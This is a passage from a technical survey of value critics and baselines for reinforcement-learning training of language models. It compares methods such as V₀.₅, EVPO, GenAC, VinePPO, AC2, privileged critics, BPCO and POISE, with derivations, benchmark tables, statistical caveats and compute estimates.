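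| Policy | Test problems | Scalar critic: error | V₀: error | Scalar critic: tracking (%) | V₀: tracking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | May recur from training | 0.113 | 0.072 | 67.5 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | New | 0.267 | 0.139 | 46.7 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | May recur from training | 0.098 | 0.098 | 60.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | New | 0.474 | 0.138 | 30.4 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | May recur from training | 0.140 | 0.099 | 54.7 | 95.6 |
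| Qwen2.5-7B | New | 0.583 | 0.165 | 50.7 | 84.0 |

The scalar critic tracked the policies poorly even where its error was fairly low. On new problems it did worse than a critic that always outputs 0.5. But this critic may be weaker than those in ordinary PPO runs, because it was trained with five passes over the data at each step, which encourages memorization, and it received only prompts as input. A critic retrained from scratch at every step reached a tracking accuracy of 79% to 88%, so a scalar critic can represent the changes. The continuously trained critic seems to have retained old results.

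V₀ also trained on data from successive stages of each run in these tests, so it was not entirely frozen either. In a separate test, it trained on early versions of a policy and judged later ones, and its ability to rank problems by difficulty remained stable.

### Combining the estimate with sampled rewards

V₀ can be wrong about an unusual problem, and a small group of answers gives a noisy average. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V₀.₅*, combine the two. Their baseline is

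b = w · m + (1 − w) · V

where m is the average reward of k sampled answers and V is V₀'s estimate. If the average has variance σ² and V₀'s estimate is off by Δ, the expected squared error of the baseline is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²Δ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = Δ² / (Δ² + σ²)

The baseline should therefore rely more on the sampled average m when V₀'s estimate V has a large error, and more on V when m is noisy. In practice, neither the squared error Δ² nor the variance σ² of m is known. Rewards in this method are −1 or 1, so the variance of m over k samples is at most 1/k, and V₀.₅ uses this limit for σ². It estimates Δ² as (m − V)² − 1/k, or as 0 if that is negative. When m and V differ by less than 1/√k, V₀.₅ therefore treats the difference as chance and uses V alone as the baseline.

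Suppose V₀ predicts that the policy has an even chance of success, which is 0 on this scale, and the policy writes four answers. If three succeed, their average reward is 0.5, which differs from V₀ by exactly 1/√4, so the baseline stays at 0. If all four succeed, the average is 1, and the estimate of Δ² and w are both 0.75. The baseline becomes 0.75, so each success still has an advantage of 0.25 before rescaling, whereas GRPO would give all four answers an advantage of 0.

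Four identical results also occur one time in eight when the chance of success really is 50%, so the method samples more answers to check whether V₀ was wrong. It adds two at a time, up to 16 per prompt, and recalculates the weight as it goes.

Zhang and colleagues used V₀.₅ to train a version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics and report a final accuracy more than 10% above GRPO and DAPO. V₀.₅ with a fixed group of four or eight answers per prompt also beat GRPO with 16 when both used the same total number of answers per update. With one or two answers per prompt, training failed to converge. Pretraining V₀ took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs. The pretraining data included earlier GRPO runs of this same Qwen model, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for a model absent from that data.

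### When a critic is worse than an average

A developer can monitor the critic and stop using it when it fails, instead of improving it. *EVPO* does this with explained variance, here 1 − Var(R − V̂) / Var(R), where R is the final reward and V̂ is the critic's estimate.

Zero turns out to be the point at which the critic becomes no better than a plain average. To see why, write the reward as R = V + ε, where V is the true value of the prefix and ε is the luck in how the answer ends. Write the critic's estimate as V̂ = V + δ, where δ is its error. Luck averages to zero from every prefix, so

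Var(R) = Var(V) + Var(ε)

The true value cancels from the difference R − V̂, which leaves ε − δ. If the critic's errors are uncorrelated with luck,

Var(R − V̂) = Var(ε) + Var(δ)

Substituting both into the definition gives

explained variance = [Var(V) − Var(δ)] / [Var(V) + Var(ε)]

The denominator is positive, so the sign of explained variance depends only on the numerator. Var(δ) is the variance of the critic's error. Var(V) is the variance of the true values across prefixes, which is also the variance of the error when every prefix gets the average value as its baseline. Explained variance is therefore positive exactly when the critic's error varies less than the error from using the average.

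For example, let Var(V) be 0.04 and Var(ε) be 0.20. A perfect critic then has an explained variance of 0.17. That falls to 0.08 if the critic's error variance is 0.02, and to −0.08 if it is 0.06.

The derivation depends on several assumptions:

- The critic serves only as a baseline, with λ = 1.
- The critic has not yet trained on the rewards in the batch. Otherwise its errors could follow the luck in those rewards, and explained variance would look too high.
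- The batch is large enough to estimate the variances. *EVPO* gives no bound on the error from small batches.
- The critic's errors average to zero, because a variance ignores any constant.

Explained variance ignores any constant error in the critic, which matters most when the policy is improving. Suppose a critic is exact, and then training raises every value by 0.3 while the critic stays the same. Its explained variance is still that of a perfect critic, but its squared error is now 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 of the plain average. Many PPO programs remove this constant error by subtracting the batch's mean advantage before the update. Without that step, a developer should also check whether the critic's average estimate matches the average reward.

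### Switching the critic on and off

EVPO computes the critic's explained variance within each group of answers to the same task. It uses the critic as the baseline if this value is positive and the group's average reward otherwise. A critic whose estimates depend only on the task's difficulty gives every answer in a group the same estimate and has an explained variance of exactly 0, so EVPO uses the critic only if its estimates also reflect what the policy has written or done.

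The table shows the best success rate each method reached in validation. WebShop is a simulated online shop. The mathematics task uses 32 competition problems, although the paper labels it MATH, which is the name of a larger benchmark.

| Task | Untrained model | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.156 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.133 | 0.611 | 0.234 | 0.684 |
| WebShop | 0.025 | 0.252 | 0.143 | 0.303 |
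| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.379 | 0.416 |

EVPO scored highest on all four tasks, including mathematics, where GRPO was slightly ahead of PPO. The size of its lead is less certain. Each score is the peak of a training curve, measured on 32 problems with 16 attempts each, so the 3.7-point lead over GRPO in mathematics is equivalent to solving little more than one extra problem. On Sokoban, a PPO variant that discards uninformative attempts reached 0.455, which makes EVPO's lead over the best alternative about half its lead over PPO. EVPO and PPO trained for 500 steps on Sokoban, while GRPO trained for only 400.

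On three of the tasks, as expected, EVPO fell back on the group average often at first and less often as the critic improved. On FrozenLake, it began to fall back more often again around step 80, when the policy stopped improving. A switch that could only turn the critic on could not have returned to the group average at that point. In tests with thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, zero worked best. Higher thresholds led to collapse late in training, and lower ones slowed early training.

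To show that a bad critic causes harm, the experimenters trained PPO on FrozenLake for 200 steps, then added random noise to every value estimate for another 150. A typical value was about 0.5, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. The success rate fell as the noise grew, and training collapsed completely at 10. This confirms that noise in the critic hurts the policy, but it does not identify the level at which the harm begins. Rewards near 0 or 1 have a variance of only about 0.25, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 already pushes explained variance below −2. A policy can evidently survive strongly negative explained variance for a while.

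### Limits of a single threshold

Zero is the right boundary for choosing between the critic and the average, but a mixture can be better than either. If both have an error variance of 0.04 and their errors are uncorrelated, an equal mixture has an error variance of 0.02. *Le Critique* (2026) fits such a mixture during training, with the critic's weight starting at zero and growing once its estimates predict rewards better than the average does. The weight settled highest on Sudoku, even though training with the critic alone worked worst there. The paper's explanation is that an untrained critic hinders the policy's early learning, and the effect compounds.

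A critic has to be more accurate if its estimates partly replace the reward. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains models to use a search tool and credits each segment of an attempt with the change in the critic's estimate across it, so each credit contains the errors of two estimates. This method beat ordinary PPO only after the critic's explained variance passed about 0.60, for both a 3-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter model.

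Even a very high explained variance does not mean that training is going well, because a critic can predict a bad policy's results as accurately as a good one's. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one variant of PPO had an explained variance above 0.95 late in every run, after its reward had collapsed.

A single error figure for a whole batch can also hide the problems on which the critic is wrong. Wen and colleagues therefore track the critic's error separately for each problem. Even on problems where they already trust the critic, they run a quarter of the attempts to the end so that they can still measure its error.

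## What the generative critic gained, and what it cost

To test whether a more accurate critic trains a better policy, Shan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GenAC, GRPO, RLOO and VC-PPO, which is PPO with a pretrained scalar critic. The methods differed only in how they computed advantages. Each run lasted 200 steps. At each step, the policy generated eight answers of up to 8,192 tokens to each of 128 mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset, and was then updated four times, on 256 answers each time.

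The table shows final accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem. The last two columns show averages over the original run and two repeats with different random seeds.

| Benchmark | RLOO | GRPO | VC-PPO | GenAC | GRPO, three runs | VC-PPO, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.79 | 26.46 | 25.83 | 30.00 | 25.07 | 26.18 |
| AMC 2023 | 68.75 | 69.69 | 70.78 | 74.53 | 69.01 | 71.30 |
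| MATH 500 | 87.64 | 87.20 | 87.54 | 87.48 | 87.34 | 87.98 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.25 | 22.92 | 21.67 | 21.88 | 22.29 | 21.95 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.94 | 52.92 | 53.50 | 54.16 | 53.07 | 53.86 |
| Minerva Math | 43.22 | 42.12 | 43.02 | 43.34 | 42.97 | 43.82 |
| Average | 49.93 | 50.22 | 50.39 | 51.90 | 49.96 | 50.85 |

GenAC had the highest average. The two methods with critics, GenAC and VC-PPO, learned faster than GRPO and RLOO at first. VC-PPO's lead then shrank, while GenAC's grew during the second half of training, so a longer run might have shown a larger difference.

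### Where the lead comes from

Almost all of GenAC's lead comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. It beat VC-PPO's three-run average by 3.8 points on the first and 3.2 on the second, but averaged 0.2 points lower on the other four benchmarks. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023 has 40, so GenAC solved little more than one extra problem on each.

The overall average gives these small benchmarks the same weight as MATH 500, with its 500 problems. If every problem counted equally, GenAC's lead over VC-PPO would shrink from 1.05 points to less than 0.1, and its lead over GRPO from 1.9 to about 0.8. (This assumes 581 problems in OlympiadBench, as in the version that Wei and colleagues used.)

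Counting every problem equally may be unfair to GenAC, because most of the problems are in the easier sets and credit assignment should matter most on hard ones. But on AIME 2025, which was at least as hard for these models as AIME 2024, GenAC scored slightly below the three-run averages of both GRPO and VC-PPO. On OlympiadBench, where nearly half of all answers were wrong, it led VC-PPO by only 0.3 points.

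### One run against three

Shan and colleagues report only one run of GenAC but three of VC-PPO, which scored 50.39, 51.23 and 50.93. The VC-PPO run in their main comparison happened to be the weakest of the three. GenAC beat the best of them by 0.67 points.

The repeated runs give a rough idea of how much of GenAC's lead could be luck. Pooled over GRPO and VC-PPO, the standard deviation between runs is 0.41 points. If GenAC's runs vary by the same amount, the difference between one run and an average of three has a standard error of

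0.41 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 0.48

With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.8 standard errors in each direction. The interval for GenAC's lead is 0.6 to 3.3 points over GRPO and −0.3 to 2.4 points over VC-PPO. This is fairly good evidence that GenAC beats GRPO in this setting, but weaker evidence that a generative critic trains a better policy than a scalar one, which is the comparison that matters for the new design.

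VC-PPO may also have been at a disadvantage. Shan and colleagues list a single λ of 1 for their runs, and VC-PPO's policy did worst at that setting in its developers' tests.

At λ = 1, a more accurate critic helps only by reducing noise, and the reduction here looks modest. On the starting policy's answers, the scalar critic's error adds at least 0.051 to the average squared advantage, and the generative critic's adds at least 0.038. If randomness in the outcomes, V(1 − V), adds another 0.10, for example, the generative critic lowers the total from 0.151 to 0.138, about 9%. A batch about 10% larger would reduce the noise by a similar amount.

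Shan and colleagues explain GenAC's growing lead by proposing that the difference between the critics widens as the policy changes. They did not measure either critic's error during joint training, so this remains a conjecture.

### Choosing the best next segment

Shan and colleagues separately tested whether each critic could identify the best next segment among eight candidates. They sampled the candidates for each of 1,024 problems and estimated each candidate's value from 32 continuations. A critic was right if it gave its highest score to the candidate with the highest estimated value.

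| Candidates | Chance (%) | Scalar critic (%) | Generative critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 49.2 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 33.2 |

The generative critic beat chance by 21 to 24 points, and the scalar critic beat it by 8 to 14. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the generative critic's lead is too large to be luck. That lead was 10.7 points with two candidates, 10.4 with four and 12.8 with eight, which is weak evidence for the paper's claim that it widens with more candidates.

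With eight candidates, the generative critic still missed the best one two times in three. Some of these misses probably come from errors in the reference values. For instance, if two candidates have true values of 0.50 and 0.55, estimates from 32 continuations of each will rank them correctly about two times in three. The critic's whole-number scale also makes ties likely between similar candidates, and the paper does not explain how the test treated ties.

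Better ranking does not directly help GenAC's policy, because at λ = 1 training never compares the scores of alternative segments. Ranking matters more for a method that bootstraps.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar problems

The pretrained critics also estimated values on problems from outside their training data. These are their mean squared errors:

| Problems | Scalar critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
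|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, as in training | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH 500, easier mathematics | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024, harder mathematics | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage was larger on all three unfamiliar datasets. Shan and colleagues conclude that it judges reasoning by patterns that carry over to new problems, while the scalar critic relies more on features of its training data.

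The percentages partly reflect how predictable each dataset is. Both critics had a lower error on AIME 2024 than on their own training distribution, probably because the policy nearly always failed on those problems. When most true values are close to 0, a critic that always gives a low score also has a small error. The largest absolute improvement was on MATH 500, where the error fell by 0.052, compared with 0.028 on AIME 2024.

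The prompt may also have given the generative critic an advantage. It includes the policy's average success rate "on the dataset", and the paper does not report whether the experimenters updated this number for each test. If they did, the generative critic had information that the scalar critic lacked, namely that MATH 500 was easier than its training problems and AIME 2024 was harder. Repeating the test with the original success rate in every prompt would separate this effect from better judgement of the reasoning.

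### The cost of a training step

Shan and colleagues estimate how much compute GenAC uses by counting arithmetic operations. A model with P parameters takes about 2P operations to read or write one token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training on a token takes about 6P, because the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes twice as many operations as the forward pass.

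Let T be the number of tokens the policy generates in a step. GRPO generates them (2PT), reads them again to record their probabilities (2PT) and trains on them (6PT), for a total of 10PT. PPO adds a scalar critic, assumed to be the same size as the policy, which reads every token (2PT) and trains on it (6PT), bringing the total to 18PT.

GenAC's critic reads the answer too, and writes about 300 tokens of reasoning for every 120-token segment. The number of tokens it processes is

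T × (1 + 300/120) = 3.5T

The critic uses 28PT of compute, at 2P per token for generation and 6P per token for training. Adding the policy's 10PT brings GenAC's total to 38PT, 2.1 times as much as PPO.

The last column of the next table covers all 200 steps and the preparation of the critic, with an average answer of 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Cost per step | Relative to PPO | Whole run, relative to GRPO |
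|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10PT | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| VC-PPO | 18PT | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| GenAC | 38PT | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| VinePPO | 78PT | 4.3 | 7.8 |

Preparing the critic accounts for 16% of GenAC's total.

The actual compute could be much higher, because the formula counts each answer only once. The critic judges a separate prefix for every segment, and each prefix repeats all the text before it. Software can store and reuse its work on this shared text during generation, but doing so in training takes special code, which the paper does not describe. A 2,048-token answer has about 17 prefixes, each with an average of about 1,024 tokens of answer and 300 of reasoning. If the program trained on each prefix separately, it would process about 11T tokens in training instead of 3.5T. A step would then take about 83PT of compute, or 4.6 times as much as PPO. The paper reports no running times that could settle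 this.

Counting operations also understates the time spent on generation, since a model writes tokens one at a time but can train on a whole text at once. In the formula, generation accounts for a fifth of GRPO's operations. In Wei and colleagues' terminal-agent runs, it took about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours, partly because the agents had to wait for their commands to run. GenAC's critic writes two and a half tokens for every token the policy writes, but it can evaluate all the segments of an answer in parallel, so the delay need not grow in proportion.

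### Reasoning compared with sampling

VinePPO estimates values by sampling continuations, whereas GenAC's critic reasons before scoring. The 78PT estimate for VinePPO assumes four continuations of 1,024 tokens from the end of every segment. By this estimate, GenAC's whole run uses 0.57 times as much compute as VinePPO's. The paper includes no policy trained with VinePPO, so it compares the two methods' compute but not their accuracy.

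Kazemnejad and colleagues measured VinePPO's training time with nine continuations per reasoning step. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's with their 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with their 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times faster with the larger model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller one. When they varied the number of continuations on the smaller model, using nine instead of one or three slowed each step but shortened training overall. Value estimates that take more compute can therefore reduce total training time, although nobody has yet measured whether GenAC's do.

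Which method is cheaper depends on the length of the answers. In a longer answer, VinePPO has more segments to continue from, and each continuation is longer too. GenAC also scores more segments, but its reasoning stays at about 300 tokens for each. For an answer of ℓ tokens, four continuations per segment add

2P × 4 × (ℓ/2)/120 = Pℓ/30

operations per token of the answer. GenAC's critic adds 28P, so the two methods cost the same at about 840 tokens. VinePPO is cheaper for shorter answers. At 4,000 tokens, its value estimates cost nearly five times as much as GenAC's. This comparison again assumes that GenAC's program processes shared text only once in training.

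### Cheaper versions that nobody has trained

Shan and colleagues did not try to minimize GenAC's compute, but they calculate how much two changes would save. Using longer segments would mean the critic scores each answer fewer times. The critic could also be trained on only some of its scores, with all of them still used to update the policy. The table applies their formula to a 4,000-token answer; PPO's figure on the same scale is 1.8.

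| Scores per answer | Scores used to train the critic | Cost per step, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 33 | 3.8 |
| 33 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 33 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.9 |

These savings are calculated, and no training run has tested how they affect accuracy. With ten scores per answer, each segment is about 400 tokens long, so the baseline could stay out of date for much longer after an error.

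Training the critic on fewer scores looks safer. All 33 scores for an answer have the same final reward as their training target, so they carry much less information than scores for 33 different answers. Li and colleagues improved a scalar critic by training it at only three positions per answer. But GenAC's critic learns by a noisier method and may need the extra samples to average out the randomness in its reasoning.

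The critic's preparation could also be shorter. The critic can skip imitating GPT-5 with little loss of accuracy, and according to the paper, its error levels off early in pretraining.

### What GRPO could do with the same compute

The benchmark comparison gave each method the same number of steps. With 4.5 times the compute, GRPO could have trained for 900 steps instead of 200, or sampled 36 answers per prompt instead of eight. It could also have trained on the 12,800 additional problems that GenAC used to prepare its critic.

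Training the baselines for more steps might not have helped much, because the paper describes them as levelling off, but larger batches might have. When Wei and colleagues increased GRPO's batch size from 256 to 1,024 without changing the number of updates, its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.8 points, and its accuracy on held-out DeepScaleR problems rose from 50.2% to 55.1%. The 1.8-point gain is almost the same as GenAC's 1.9-point lead over GRPO, for about the same increase in compute. Wei and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model and different benchmarks, so the match may be a coincidence. Increasing the batch size further to 4,096 did not improve the benchmark average, so extra compute may not help GRPO indefinitely.

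Shan and colleagues argue that GenAC makes up for its extra compute by learning more from each step and by continuing to improve after the other methods level off. The gain per step would have to be very large. By their formula, the compute for GRPO's entire run would cover preparing GenAC's critic and about 16 steps of joint training, or about 32 at the shorter answer lengths of early training. The compute for VC-PPO's run would cover about 73 steps at the average length. Their curves show accuracy by step, not by compute. The case for GenAC therefore depends mainly on whether it reaches an accuracy that the other methods cannot reach with any reasonable amount of compute.

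### A follow-up that drops the reasoning

No other team appears to have published a rerun of GenAC. The closest follow-up is Wen and colleagues' Actor-Critic with Action Chunking (AC2). They credit GenAC with the idea of using the language model itself as the critic, but they leave out the written reasoning. AC2's prompt instructs the critic to answer immediately with a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in at most four tokens. The policy and the critic are the same network.

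AC2 also relies on its critic much more than GenAC does. It trains on olympiad proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. Once the critic is accurate enough on a problem, the policy usually writes only 10,000 more tokens from a stored prefix, and the critic's score at the end replaces the reward. By step 200, the critic was accurate enough on about 70% of the sampled problems.

On 60 olympiad problems, AC2 reached a mean score of 20.57%, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less compute to generate answers, not counting compute for the critic, training or grading. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the two methods levelled off at about the same score.

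A critic that writes only a number can thus be accurate enough to replace the reward on many problems. However, AC2's critic sometimes sees a correct solution, and it judges much longer pieces of text than GenAC's critic, whose segments average 120 tokens. When Wen and colleagues shortened AC2's pieces from 10,000 tokens to 2,000, the score peaked at 16.62% and later fell to 13.57%, although this change also altered where the prefixes could end. They did not test a version that reasons first, so their results do not show how much accuracy reasoning would add.

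The reasoning accounts for nearly all of the extra compute GenAC uses over PPO. With four tokens per score instead of 300, the critic would process 1.03T tokens instead of 3.5T, and a step would use about 18.3PT, almost the same as PPO. If the reasoning contributes only a small part of GenAC's accuracy, dropping it would be an easy way to save compute.

### Longer tasks and newer rivals

GenAC's policy wrote answers of about 2,000 tokens on average and 4,000 late in training. Researchers have since trained policies with scalar critics on much longer tasks, such as the terminal tasks of Wei and colleagues. A generative critic might help more on such tasks because there is more credit to assign, but it would also have far more to read and score. At 120 tokens per segment, it would have to reason more than 400 times to score a 50,000-token answer.

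The method would also need changes to work for agents. It splits text at full stops and line breaks, which suits written mathematics better than commands and program output. The published version of GenAC also takes its first baseline from a group of answers, so it has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group. The critic could score the prompt alone instead, but Shan and colleagues did not train a policy that way.

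The largest policy trained with GenAC has 8 billion parameters. S3AC, the scalar-critic recipe of Shen and colleagues, has worked for policies with up to 397 billion. At that size, every training step with GenAC would require a second very large model to generate more text than the policy does. A smaller critic would need less compute, but in the tests on a frozen policy, smaller generative critics were less accurate.

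Several better scalar critics have appeared since VC-PPO, the only one compared with GenAC in training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, SP³O beat its PPO baseline by 2.0 points, TPPO, from Wang and colleagues, beat its PPO baseline by 8.4, and GenAC beat VC-PPO by 1.05. We can't rank the methods by these gains, because the training problems and the strength of the baselines differ. The papers on S3AC, SP³O, TPPO and the binned critic of *Start Classifying* report no comparison with GenAC. All four critics still use a single forward pass, so each needs much less compute per step than a critic that writes 300 tokens for every segment.

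## Critics given a reference solution or the policy's internal states

A critic is needed only during training, so it can be given information that the policy will never have, such as the answer key. A critic with this information is called a privileged critic. The idea comes from robotics. *Le Critique* recounts that researchers in 2017 trained a policy on camera images while giving its critic the exact state of the simulator.

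A language-model critic can use extra information instead of written reasoning. If the policy writes that x = 0 is the only solution, the critic can redo the algebra or check a reference solution that lists x = 0 and x = 2/3. In the circuit task, an ordinary critic has to evaluate the whole circuit to judge the line "The output is 1", while a critic given the correct output only has to compare two digits, which takes very little sequential computation.

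### When hidden information leaves the gradient unbiased

A baseline must not depend on the action it is weighing, and this limits what a critic may see. *Le Critique* and Wei and colleagues give the same sufficient condition: given the prefix s, the hidden information z must be independent of the current action a. The average of the product below then splits into a product of averages, and the second average is zero, as before:

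E[ b(s, z) ∇ log π(a | s) | s ] = E[ b(s, z) | s ] · E[ ∇ log π(a | s) | s ] = 0

A reference solution meets the condition. It existed before the policy started writing, so the policy's choice of the next token cannot affect it.

Giving the critic the answer's own final reward violates the condition. Suppose the policy is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, one of which always leads to success and the other to failure. A critic given only the prefix estimates 0.5, so the good token gets an advantage of +0.5 and the bad one −0.5. A critic also given the reward estimates 1 when the policy chooses the good token and 0 when it chooses the bad one. These predictions are perfect, but they make both advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing.

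For the same reason, the critic must not use the rest of the answer or any feedback on it. It can use other answers to the same prompt, and their rewards, because the policy sampled them independently. RLOO's baseline can therefore count as a privileged critic that needs no training and uses only the other answers' rewards.

The condition applies to each action separately. If a hidden test runs after an agent's third turn, the baseline for the fourth turn can use its result, but the baselines for the first three cannot. In HalfCheetah, Wei and colleagues gave their critic the reward accumulated before the current action, a quantity already fixed when the policy chose that action.

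Hidden information that meets the condition is sure to leave the gradient unbiased only at λ = 1. At lower values of λ, errors in the critic's later estimates can still bias the update.

### Why a perfect critic would not need the answer key

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, point out that the prompt already determines the reference answer, so a perfect critic would gain nothing from seeing it. It would also gain nothing from seeing the other answers in a group, because for a given policy and prefix they don't affect how the answer being scored ends.

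Both kinds of information can help real critics, which are far from perfect. With a reference answer, the critic does not have to solve the problem itself, and the current policy's other answers show how well it handles the problem. A perfect critic could benefit only from information that the prompt does not determine, such as an opponent's cards in a card game.

### A critic that sees the solution or the other answers

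*Le Critique*, by researchers at Mistral AI and in Montreal, compares three baselines for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model: the group average, an ordinary scalar critic, and the same critic with hidden information in its input. Both critics started as copies of the policy with a new output layer and were trained for 20 updates before policy training began. Because λ was 1 throughout, the hidden information could help the policy only by reducing noise.

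| Task | What the privileged critic saw | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of generated puzzles | The correct answer | 1 or 8 |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's output or a possible input | The other three answers and their rewards | 4 |
| Sudoku, filling one cell per turn | The solved grid | 4 |

The privileged critic produced the highest training reward in all four settings. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while the privileged critic beat both by a margin that grew during training. The privileged critic had no answer key there, so a task without reference solutions can still provide useful hidden information.

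The privileged critic's gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight answers per prompt. To judge a Sudoku move, a critic has to know whether the partly filled grid can still be completed, which means solving much of the puzzle unless it is given the solved grid. The privileged critic also improved explained variance in every setting, again most on Sudoku and least in that Reasoning Gym setting.

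The results are averaged over two or three runs, but they measure reward on the training tasks rather than performance on separate tests. The two critics used the same hardware, so the comparison between them is fair. The comparison with the group average is less fair because a critic added two machines with eight GPUs each, which doubled the hardware on Reasoning Gym and increased it by half on Sudoku.

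The mixture of critic and group average from the same paper, TETHER, used an ordinary critic. It beat that critic used alone on every task but did worse than the group average on Sudoku, where the privileged critic did best.

These experiments may understate what critics can do. In a further test on Reasoning Gym, lowering the policy's λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved results with both critics. At that setting, the final reward still has 40% of its full weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer. A search over only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would have missed this improvement.

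Self-distillation is another way to use a reference solution. The model predicts each next token when given the solution, and the policy is trained to match those predictions without it. This method can also use feedback on the finished answer, which a baseline cannot. But it changes the goal of training, and the policy may imitate steps that make sense only to someone who has seen the solution.

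### Fixing the critic before giving it the answer

Qi and colleagues first worked out why ordinary critic training was unstable, then tested whether hidden information helped. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100% on such a small set, so failure would suggest a flaw in the method. They developed their recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO), by changing one component at a time.

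Standard PPO collapsed even at λ = 1. PPO limits the relative change in a token's probability, so with a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one of 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Limiting the absolute change instead made training stable at λ = 1, but it became unstable again at λ = 0.99, when the policy began to depend on the critic's estimates. The λ = 0.99 setting then served as a stress test for the next changes.

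An ordinary scalar critic can output any number, including values above 1 or below 0 that no success rate can have. BPCO converts the raw output z into a value between 0 and 1:

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

This removed the extreme estimates and let the reward approach 100%. Training the critic on final rewards alone, as VC-PPO does, helped further. With bootstrapped targets, explained variance had quickly risen to nearly 1 because the critic was predicting targets made largely from its own estimates, but training remained unstable.

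BPCO also stops rescaling the advantages in each batch. Suppose a policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic estimates 0.99 everywhere. Successes then get an advantage of +0.01 and failures get −0.99, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes every advantage about ten times larger when the policy has little left to learn. Subtracting the batch's average advantage can also turn a small positive advantage negative. Without the rescaling, the training reward was about the same, but the model did better on AIME 2025 problems.

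The team showed the critic the reference answer only after that. Training rewards rose faster and explained variance increased, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined. By the end of such a run, the policy had written about 1,000 answers to each problem, so a better critic may have made the policy overfit sooner.

The reference answer was more useful with 40,300 problems, where it sped up training and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. Official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 of the problems had them.

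Even without hidden information, BPCO did better than both an earlier critic recipe and a group baseline on this larger set. It used one answer per prompt, while the group baseline used 16 answers for each of fewer prompts. On two 30-billion-parameter models, BPCO beat the earlier critic recipe both times. It beat the group baseline on one model and roughly tied with it on the other. Qi and colleagues gave each method the same total number of answers, but this comparison doesn't count the critic's compute and memory.

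Better predictions did not always produce a better policy. In one experiment, another language model graded open-ended answers against a written rubric. Showing the critic the rubric raised the critic's explained variance but did not improve the policy. A better critic may help little when noise is not what limits the policy.

### Reading the value from the policy itself

POISE, the method of *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaces the critic with a linear regression on the policy's internal states. For Qwen3-4B, the regression takes 5,123 numbers as input: the average state of one layer over the last ten tokens of the prompt, the same average over the last ten tokens of the reasoning, and three measures of how uncertain the policy was while writing. Training already computes these states, so the regression adds almost no computation.

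The policy's internal states at the end of an answer depend on every action in it, so they cannot be used to predict that answer's baseline. POISE therefore samples two answers to each prompt and trains a regression to predict each answer's reward from the internal states of the other. This prediction serves as the baseline, and it estimates how likely the policy is to solve the problem rather than whether the answer that supplied the states is right.

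An experiment on mathematics shows what happens when the baseline breaks the independence condition. These are average scores in percent over seven benchmarks:

| Source of the baseline | Answers per prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 25.8 |
| Internal states from the same answer | 1 | 40.7 |
| Internal states from the prompt only | 1 | 47.5 |
| Full-size PPO critic | 1 | 49.3 |
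| Internal states from the other answer (POISE) | 2 | 50.1 |

The version that read the same answer it was evaluating scored 9.4 points lower than POISE. Using only one answer per prompt does not explain the drop, because the prompt-only version did the same and scored 6.8 points higher than the same-answer version. POISE's 0.8-point lead over the PPO critic could be due to chance, but POISE did not need a second large model.

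The main experiment used training problems from six fields, including mathematics, programming and science, and gave each method the same compute budget, which is rare in these comparisons. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, POISE scored 58.10% with Qwen3-4B and 49.92% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. DAPO, the refined critic-free method, scored 56.75% and 47.96% using eight answers per prompt. RLOO with two answers per prompt, where the baseline is just the other answer's reward, scored 56.42% and 48.32%. The regression therefore added more than 1.5 points over using the other answer's reward as the baseline.

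POISE gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as GRPO does. Its results show that the network's internal states from one forward pass contain usable information about a problem's difficulty. POISE does not test whether those states also indicate when an answer goes wrong, and it leaves estimates for individual tokens to future work.

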